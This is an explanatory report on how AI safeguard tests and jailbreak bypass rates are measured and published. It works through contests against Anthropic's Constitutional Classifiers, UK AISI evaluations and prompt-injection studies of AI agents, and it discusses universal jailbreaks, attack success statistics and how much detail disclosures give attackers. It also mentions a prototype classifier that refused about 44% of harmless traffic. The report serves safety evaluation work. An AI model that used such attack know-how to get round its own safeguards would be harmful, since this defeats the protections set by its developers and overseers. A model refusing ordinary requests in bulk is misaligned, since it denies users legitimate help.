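# Publishing Safeguard Test Results and Bypass Rates for AI Models

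## What a bypass rate measures and what a report can reveal

Companies that build large AI models use safeguards, which are any measures meant to keep people from using the models to do harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Testers attack the safeguards before and after a model's release, and the developer, or whoever ran the test, decides how much of the results to publish. Readers most often see the bypass rate, which is the share of attack attempts that get past the safeguards in a stated test. Research papers call this the attack success rate. Its value depends heavily on how the testers counted.

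### Safeguards and the people who attack them

Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes the usual method, in which human evaluators rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they rated well more likely. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Many developers add a misuse classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Access limits and monitoring add further layers, so a request that gets past one safeguard may still be stopped by another. A test of the model alone can therefore give quite different results from a test of the model with its classifier.

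A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few behaviours. A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to look for jailbreaks. Some red teams work for the developer and others for public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, and public contests work similarly. Anthropic invited the public to attack its misuse classifiers in February 2025, and a month later Gray Swan AI opened a contest with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people entered it, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

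People disagree about whether to publish what these testers find. Outsiders can check a developer's claim that its own model is safe only if they see the results and enough of the method to judge them. Buyers and regulators want to compare models, and other researchers want to know what needs fixing. But attackers can read the same report. Results for each model show them which is weakest, and a description of the weakness helps them find a jailbreak faster. The weakness also remains until the developer fixes it, which takes time.

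### Three measures and their blind spots

A bypass rate averages over attempts that may have little in common. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes an example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025. Its staff tested an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, by planting malicious instructions in material the agent had to read. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. The average doesn't show how widely the tasks differed in success rate and in the damage a success would do.

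The second measure is a yes-or-no result for whether the testers found a universal jailbreak. It concerns the worst case, since one such jailbreak gives anyone who has it access to nearly everything the safeguards protect. But each test sets its own threshold for "universal", and a jailbreak may work on some requests and fail on others. In the Gray Swan contest, a single attack template worked on 58% of all target behaviours with one Google model and on 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One tester might call that template universal and another might not. A "no" can follow a week's search by two people or a year's search by hundreds, and it leaves out any narrow jailbreaks the testers found, even though a narrow jailbreak is enough for someone who wants help with one specific crime.

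Search cost is the time or money a tester spends before finding a working jailbreak. It can show progress that the other measures miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes frontier safeguards as consistently breakable by both human experts and attack algorithms, but adds that developers have greatly increased the effort required. A yes-or-no result would be "yes" both before and after that improvement. However, search cost depends on the searcher as much as on the safeguard, so ten hours for an expert with special access is not equivalent to ten hours for a newcomer. It also covers only the first discovery, and anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can use it with almost no further time or money. An attacker can also search on a different model from the target. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended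 to work on weaker ones as well.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a safeguard lets through 4% of attempts at some request, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.96^50, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. A developer could truthfully report either 4% or 87% for the same safeguard. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

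The formula assumes that every request has the same p, but real requests differ. If half of the requests in a test succeed 8% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 4%, but an attacker who tries each request 50 times will succeed on about 49% of them instead of 87%. CAISI's data show this effect. When its staff repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had succeeded 57% of the time, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

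Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They model each request's chance of success as drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). When more requests have a success chance close to zero, α is smaller and the bypass rate rises more slowly. With α at 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the bypass rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

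The ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A table of single-attempt rates would have ranked them in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying that long.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from the *Second Key Update* of November 2025, where Bengio and colleagues write in the highlights that sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards around half of the time when they have ten attempts. The press release, Kyodo News PR Wire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, uses much the same general wording, but the body of the update is more specific. It gives success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that make it break the rules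 it works under, often by hiding them in a web page or an email. The developers themselves reported the rates, which cover major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 and fell over that period. The figure therefore supports a claim about AI agents under manipulation as of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence on whether a classifier against weapons requests withstands attacks.

Bengio and colleagues trace the data to the Gray Swan contest, whose results can be expressed as several different bypass rates. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times, or on about 3.4% of attempts. The rate was 12.7% per user session, in which a participant may try several times. It was 100% per target behaviour, because every model failed on every behaviour at least once. The organisers then built a benchmark from attacks that had worked and ran it on 19 models. The attacks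 succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour, and on nearly all of them with ten queries for most models.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose 1,000 attempts, drawn at random from a defined set, all fail. The true bypass rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. That value is the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n failures and no successes. The bound is informative but only modestly reassuring, because if the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker making 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

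Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research arm, explains that how much a test with no harmful outputs can show depends on how rare the harm is. A few hundred prompts without a harmful output are strong evidence that the harm occurs in fewer than 1% of attempts. But if a harm occurs once in 100,000 attempts, 100,000 trials would still find no instance of it 37% of the time. Test prompts are also rarely independent, because people write them in families from a few templates. With 25 prompts per family and a mild correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this correction as rough.

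More seriously, the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. An attacker who studies the target and builds on what partly works chooses each attempt based on earlier results, rather than at random from a set of prompts. CAISI measured the difference on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on others. Their best attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

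Kaur argues that if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, and fails to break a safeguard, a reader should count one failed trial, not a hundred. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the procedure separates weak safeguards from strong ones. In her illustration, if a red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, its failure to break a system multiplies the odds that the system is strong by 9. If it breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. To estimate the rate for weak systems, testers can run the same procedure on a model with a known weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none report the result.

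### When two rates can be compared

Most readers want to compare one model with another, or this year's safeguards with last year's. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, gives two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A threat model defines such a quantity by stating what counts as success, what population of harmful requests the test requests represent, and what resources the attacker has. The second is measurement validity, which means that the test must capture the quantity it claims to capture. This requires test requests that really are harmful and a grader that applies the success rule accurately. The paper points out that nobody would compare two-year survival under a new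 drug with three-year survival under the old one, yet research on jailbreaks contains comparisons of this sort.

One well-cited study reported a bypass rate of 89% for its own method on Meta's Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established rival. It drew 392 responses to each request for its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for grading, but drew only one response per request for the rival. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%, so the gap may be due more to the number of responses than to the method.

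Another study compared 17 jailbreak methods, with around 50 attempts each, against a baseline of sending the plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the plain request 50 attempts, on Llama 2 7B with the randomness of its answers turned up. This succeeded for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in the study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The graders were not identical, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but the advantage of the elaborate methods looks small.

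The same study also fails on validity. It concluded that OpenAI's models were most vulnerable on political activities, with a rate above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found that a full answer would clearly break the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would plainly be allowed for two, so a model that answered those two had not failed.

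Grading causes the least visible errors. Testers usually leave the grading to another program, and the rate they measure is

measured rate = (share of true successes the grader catches) × (true rate) + (share of failed attempts it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − true rate).

Two systems with the same true bypass rate of 50% can appear 14 points apart, even if the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, the grader might catch 90% of the successful bypasses and wrongly count 30% of the failed attempts as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the other, it might catch 76% and wrongly count 16%, which gives 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published case in which the order of two Anthropic models changed with the grader. Fixed rules gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while grading by a language model gave 64% and 36%.

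The gap can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which relies on translation, scored 96.0% when the grader only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read the 50 final responses from one model themselves and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had not validated the stricter grader, so 2.7% may also be inaccurate, but 96% clearly overstates how often the attack produced harmful help.

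None of this applies to red teaming that searches for examples. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt it because one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate.

### What a reader needs beside the number

A bypass rate applies to a particular model and classifier on a particular date. Either can change while the product's name stays the same, so readers need the version of both. They also need to know what the target requests were, at least by category, with some assurance that answering them would do harm. They need the number of attempts behind each success, and they need to know what was counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists four harmful outcomes among 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses.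 The share of responses that were harmful is more relevant, because responses are what users receive, but it cannot be calculated from the card.

The attackers' skill, time and access matter, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows, and so does the grading rule, which can move a result from one end of the scale to the other. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, is the easiest item to forget. A developer can lower the bypass rate at any time by blocking more requests, including harmless ones such as chemistry homework questions, and a classifier that blocks everything has a bypass rate of zero but is useless. Even Kaur's reporting template, with 22 fields, has none for false positives. Current disclosures fall far short of that template. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave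 both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

### Five levels of detail

Reports on safeguard tests differ in how much they disclose, and a five-level scale makes them easier to compare. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest on hidden instructions to AI agents. The contest can serve as an example because its organisers published something at every level.

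| Level | What the report reveals | What the contest's organisers published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a test took place, by whom and for how long | A public contest with 464 participants and 13 frontier models |
| 2 | The headline result | 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts, and no model held out |
| 3 | Results by model or harm domain | From 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
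| 4 | The type of weakness | Instructions in outside content that take effect without a trace in the agent's final answer |
| 5 | The working attack | 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open model |

An attacker learns almost nothing from levels 1 and 2 except that a break is possible. At level 3, a report starts to direct attackers to a target, and it also becomes useful to a buyer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, publishes results on weapons and cyber misuse at this level. At level 4 the reader learns where to look for a bypass, and at level 5 the reader gets the bypass itself.

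Publishers also make choices within a level. The 95 attacks on Qwen had failed against every closed model in the contest, which limits what an attacker gains from them. The organisers of the earlier Gray Swan contest printed shortened examples of successful attacks, and they planned a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse.

Most of the information a reader needs to interpret a bypass rate is low on this scale. The model version, the number of attempts, the grading rule and the false positive rate reveal little or nothing about how to break a safeguard. The exceptions are the exact target requests and a full account of the attackers' methods, which can reach level 4 or 5. Safety is therefore a good reason for a developer to withhold a jailbreak, but it does not justify omitting the number of attempts.

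## Anthropic's public challenge to its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has developed a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, a set of misuse classifiers that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 3 February 2025 it announced that people had attacked the safeguard for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and it invited the public to try. Ten days later it reported that someone had found one. Anthropic has since tested several newer versions.

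### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the design. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that sorts topics into forbidden and permitted. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on all these topics. The team expands this set by translating and rephrasing the examples and adding known kinds of jailbreak, then trains the classifiers on the results and a set of harmless conversations.

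One classifier reads the user's request, and a second reads the answer as Claude writes it. After each word fragment, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Over two months, they tried to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if it covered at least half as much of a checklist as answers from a model without safeguards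 did. Participants knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

No participant got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the result, estimates that participants spent over 3,000 hours trying. That figure is the low end of an estimate based on usage logs and participants' reports of their time. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

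The post gives only this yes-or-no result, but the paper also covers partial successes. Participants filed 113 reports, and the team excluded 28, mostly because they were inapplicable or off topic. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail threshold. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and only four contained an answer to the hardest.

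One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more word fragments through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues left it out of their counts because the classifier had worked. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, though a customer would still call it a failed safeguard. The grader also made errors in the attackers' favour. Many of the high-scoring answers the team read matched items on the checklist without giving instructions anyone could follow, so the nine reports probably overstate how much the participants obtained.

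The most important qualification is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that the prototype "refused too many harmless queries" but did not give the figure. No company could sell a chatbot that refuses almost half of its users' requests. The first bounty therefore shows that very strict classifiers can resist universal jailbreaks for two months, but it is weak evidence about classifiers that a company could deploy.

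### The automated test

For the second test, the team built classifiers that were less strict, needed less compute, and covered only chemical weapons. It then tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power. In a random sample of 5,000 user conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues add that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Students and chemists would therefore see a larger increase in refusals than the average suggests.

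The 86% comes from unusually effective prompts, because before the test the team discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. It therefore does not mean that most attacks on Claude succeed. The paper also gives rates for a random sample of the prompts that bounty participants typed. About 14% of these succeeded against a safety-trained model without classifiers, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers added. The 14% is about a sixth of the automated test's 86%, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the forbidden question while trying to get it answered.

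Both sets of prompts were also fixed in advance, and a fixed set can greatly understate what a determined person will achieve, as CAISI's tailored attacks showed. The less strict classifiers still needed a test against people who could adapt their attacks.

### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could use a public website to try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader showed participants whether they had passed. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

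Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort, counting only people who passed at least one level. A footnote gives totals of 13,960 users, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours for everyone who tried. Four participants or teams passed all eight levels, which is 1.2% of the smaller group and 0.03% of the larger one. Anthropic was right to use the smaller group for its headline figures, even though it gives a higher bypass rate, because many of the other users were probably just curious.

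All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks. The number of successes is therefore one, two or four, depending on whether it covers only the universal jailbreak, includes the borderline one, or includes everyone who got all eight answers.

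Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by following it, which is slow and difficult. In normal operation, Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and then update the classifiers. Both points are fair, but the grader sometimes made the demo harder. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

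The public message changed several times in those two weeks. On 3 February Anthropic reported that over 3,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Two days later it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. On 9 February Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). On 13 February Anthropic announced that one of the four winning jailbreaks was universal, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It published the winners' names on 18 February.

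Each statement matched what Anthropic had established at the time, and the company kept a dated change log at the bottom of the original post, so readers can reconstruct the sequence. But the summary at the top still describes only the first two tests. Someone who reads only the summary will learn that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack, but not that a universal jailbreak followed.

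### Is a universal jailbreak the right thing to count?

On the day of the announcement, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was disappointed Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues based the criterion on an attacker who has no scientific training and wants to carry out a long technical process. Such an attacker cannot check the model's answers, and so needs a jailbreak that works reliably. The attacker also needs detailed help with nearly every step. A jailbreak that works on three questions out of ten would leave the attacker stuck on one of the others.

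The paper illustrates the argument with a simple model in which an attacker must complete N steps in a row. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from an unguarded AI model, and 50% of the time with half the detail. The model assumes that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, based on the results of the best bounty participant. The chance of completing each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so the chance of completing all of them is 0.77^N, compared with 0.95^N without the classifiers. For a process of 50 steps, the chance falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

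The result depends heavily on the number of steps, N. For a five-step process, the same formula gives 77% without the classifiers and 27% with them, so partial help would still be dangerous. The model also assumes that attackers never repeat a failed step or fill a gap from another source, and that all steps are equally hard. Sharma and colleagues present it as an illustration, not an estimate. It supports their criterion for a novice who needs help throughout, but provides little evidence about a trained chemist who is missing only one piece of information.

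Willison's post contains some evidence for Anthropic's side. He pasted the demo's first question, about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, into a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek and got a confident answer. If another public model already answers a question, a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer only that question adds little danger. This would not hold for questions that no other model answers.

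Anthropic's documents also use "universal" inconsistently. The 2025 paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, but the bounty required answers to all ten questions. A later Anthropic paper restates the original definition as "a majority". By that standard, and at the half-detail threshold, the nine reports that answered more than six questions would arguably have counted as universal jailbreaks, though the grading problems might have ruled some of them out. Willison's objection is therefore strongest against the announcement, which reported only the yes-or-no result, while the paper also showed the partial failures.

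### What Anthropic disclosed about the attacks

Anthropic's account of the demo reached level 4 on the scale of detail. It listed the broad types of strategy that worked best and gave one brief example, but did not publish the winning prompts. Participants could report jailbreaks through a feedback form, and Anthropic asked them to follow its disclosure policy.

The 2025 paper went further in its appendix, which reproduces parts of two bounty submissions to show how the grader had overrated some answers. These excerpts include the wording of prompts that got past the classifiers. This is level 5 in form, but the team had concluded that the answers were of little practical use, and it blacked out parts of the text. To protect the system, Sharma and colleagues also omitted some details of how they built the classifiers. But they published the complete rules on chemical weapons, presumably because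 the rules would help an attacker far less than knowing what the classifiers miss.

In January 2026 Anthropic described two classes of weakness in the older classifiers and illustrated each with an invented example. This disclosure was again at level 4, close to level 5. Anthropic also published a new design meant to fix the weaknesses, much as in coordinated disclosure. This approach protects users only if the new design has already replaced the old one wherever the weaknesses matter. Tests of the final version included a month-long trial on traffic to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear how many other models still relied on the older classifiers.

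### The next generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four systems. The first was a version of the older design. The second used a single "exchange classifier" that judged each answer together with the request that produced it. This stopped more attacks but took 50% more compute to run. The third reduced the compute by using two stages, in which a lightweight classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The final system, which the paper calls production-grade, uses a probe as its first stage. A probe is a very small classifier that uses the internal signals Claude already produces while writing, so it needs almost no extra compute.

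The bounty for these systems used eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This partly answers Willison's objection, because the headline measure now includes some attacks that fall short of universal, though it still excludes those that answer five questions or fewer.

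| System | Bounty queries | Attacks answering more than five of eight | Attacks answering all eight | Share of user traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

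The production-grade system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at about 0.005 per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the older design, but it also faced the fewest queries. If it were exactly as weak as the older design, and successes arrived independently at a constant rate, a search of 198,000 queries would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. About 12% of such searches would still find one or none, and about 32% would find no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The result is encouraging, but it does not firmly establish that the new system is stronger than the older design, and the evidence that it is stronger than the two-stage system is even weaker.

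Anthropic also changed the bounty's rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants therefore had less reason to report partial successes, which could have lowered the count even if the safeguard had stayed the same. But the larger prize and the sample questions participants received should have made the test harder for the defenders.

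Results for the two-stage system depended on who tested it. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper thanks the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI for testing versions of the classifiers, but does not attribute specific results to them.

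The time participants spent finding jailbreaks also suggests, though uncertainly, that the newer designs are harder to break. For the older design, participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four jailbreaks that answered every question. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours, and it did not answer all eight questions. With so few successes, one lucky or unusually skilled participant could change the comparison.

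A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. A count of successful attacks does not measure this loss. The team is concerned by the gap between the two attacks' scores because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

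### From papers to summaries and system cards

Anthropic's public summary of the new work leaves out much of the detail in the paper. It mentions the 1,700 hours of testing, the single high-risk vulnerability and the lack of a universal jailbreak against the final system. It omits the universal jailbreak found against the exchange classifier and those that outside experts found against the two-stage system. Anthropic also writes that "one universal jailbreak was found" against the first generation, which matches the 2025 demo but excludes four more reported in the paper.

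The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. This compares the new rate of 0.05% with an increase of 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, which was not statistically significant. In the 2026 paper's own measurements, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The summary uses the most favourable comparison, though none is exact because the rates come from different models and periods.

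The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives results for prompt injection with and without extra safeguards, from a test with around 600 scenarios. Opus 4 withstood 71% of attacks on its own and 89% with the safeguards. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 withstood 74% and 88%. Readers can compare the two numbers to separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards. Willison, who reproduced the figures, wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade". The same card gives no results for nuclear risks, because a US government agency evaluates those and shares only high-level measures and guidance, even with Anthropic.

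Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) introduced harder safeguard tests. Harder tests can reveal weaknesses that older ones miss, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones unless the developer also runs the old test on the new model or the new test on an old model.

Up to early 2026, Anthropic's technical reporting became fuller in the ways that matter most for Willison's objection. The 2026 paper gives numbers of queries, counts of partial failures and false positive rates for four systems. But it omits how many questions each report answered and which questions were hardest, both of which the 2025 paper included. This record does not show whether the system cards of late 2026 continued the improvement. The yes-or-no claim remained central to the company's public position. In June 2026, when the US government acted over a reported jailbreak of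 Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and "non-universal".

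## The UK AI Security Institute's reports, from unnamed to named models

Anthropic designed and publicly reported the tests of its own classifiers. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, so readers have more reason to trust its results. But AISI left out the models' names in two of its main comparisons of safeguards, in May 2024 and December 2025, so readers could not connect those results to any product. Its reports on single models name the model. OpenAI wrote the public account of one of AISI's most recent safeguard tests, which was on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

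### Colour names in May 2024

AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results in May 2024 in a post titled *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five publicly available models from major developers and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI's *Fourth progress report* dates the tests to April 2024.

The safeguard results cover every model except Yellow, perhaps because AISI limited some tests to the more capable models. Staff first asked each model undisguised harmful questions. They then wrote one attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on questions they had held back. Some questions came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and others from a private set. An automated grader, backed by human experts, judged whether the model had complied. AISI recorded the first answer and the most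 compliant of five answers.

Without an attack, most of the models rarely complied, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private harmful questions. With an attack, all four complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. If attempts are independent, even a model that complies on 45% of single attempts would comply at least once in five 95% of the time. The attacks were simple. They either placed the question in a template or followed a few steps that a program could carry out, and they needed only the interface that ordinary customers use.

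AISI also checked whether its attacks made the models less competent by asking harmless questions on similar subjects before and after applying an attack. The share of correct answers did not fall substantially. The two attacks that Anthropic later ran on Claude Opus 4 lowered the model's science scores far more. How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

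Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* repeated the general warning. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know which models AISI had tested or whether they were the latest versions. A company could learn that one leading model answered more than a quarter of a set of harmful questions without any attack, but not whether its own staff were using that model. AISI did give each developer detailed findings on its own model.

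The colours probably hid less from a skilled attacker than from an ordinary reader. AISI used the same colours throughout the post, including for tests of science knowledge and software skills, several of which were public. Someone could run the public tests on the leading models and look for a match with Green, which scored slightly below human experts on science questions and completed fewer than 10% of short software tasks. An attacker could also try simple jailbreaks on each model in turn, without first working out which one was Green.

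### Expert time as a public measure

In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, so it reported how many hours experts needed to find one.

The best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second.

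The measure is how long red teamers work before they have a single attack that makes the model comply with a high share of requests it was trained to refuse. The two finished attacks performed about equally well, so the comparison shows the difference in effort at roughly the same level of success. A bypass rate instead measures success over a fixed number of attempts. In its wider comparison of search times, AISI also required the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, since an answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It also expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

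The 40-fold difference partly reflects whether a known jailbreak still worked. The seven hours include the time spent discovering a weakness, while the 10 minutes exclude the time other people had spent discovering the public one. Blocking known jailbreaks matters for safety, because many attackers will start with what they can find online, but the difference doesn't mean that finding a new jailbreak had become 40 times harder.

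Luck also affects the comparison, because AISI gives only one search time for each system. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, so that search times follow an exponential distribution. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). Here the ratio is 42 (seven hours against 10 minutes), which gives a chance of about 2%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real search times may vary less than this model implies. Even so, the result is good evidence that the second system was harder to break, though it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much harder.

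Expert hours may also become less informative as attackers automate their searches. In February 2026 AISI published research on a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the searching, a report needs to give the computing cost as well as the human hours.

### Why search time varies

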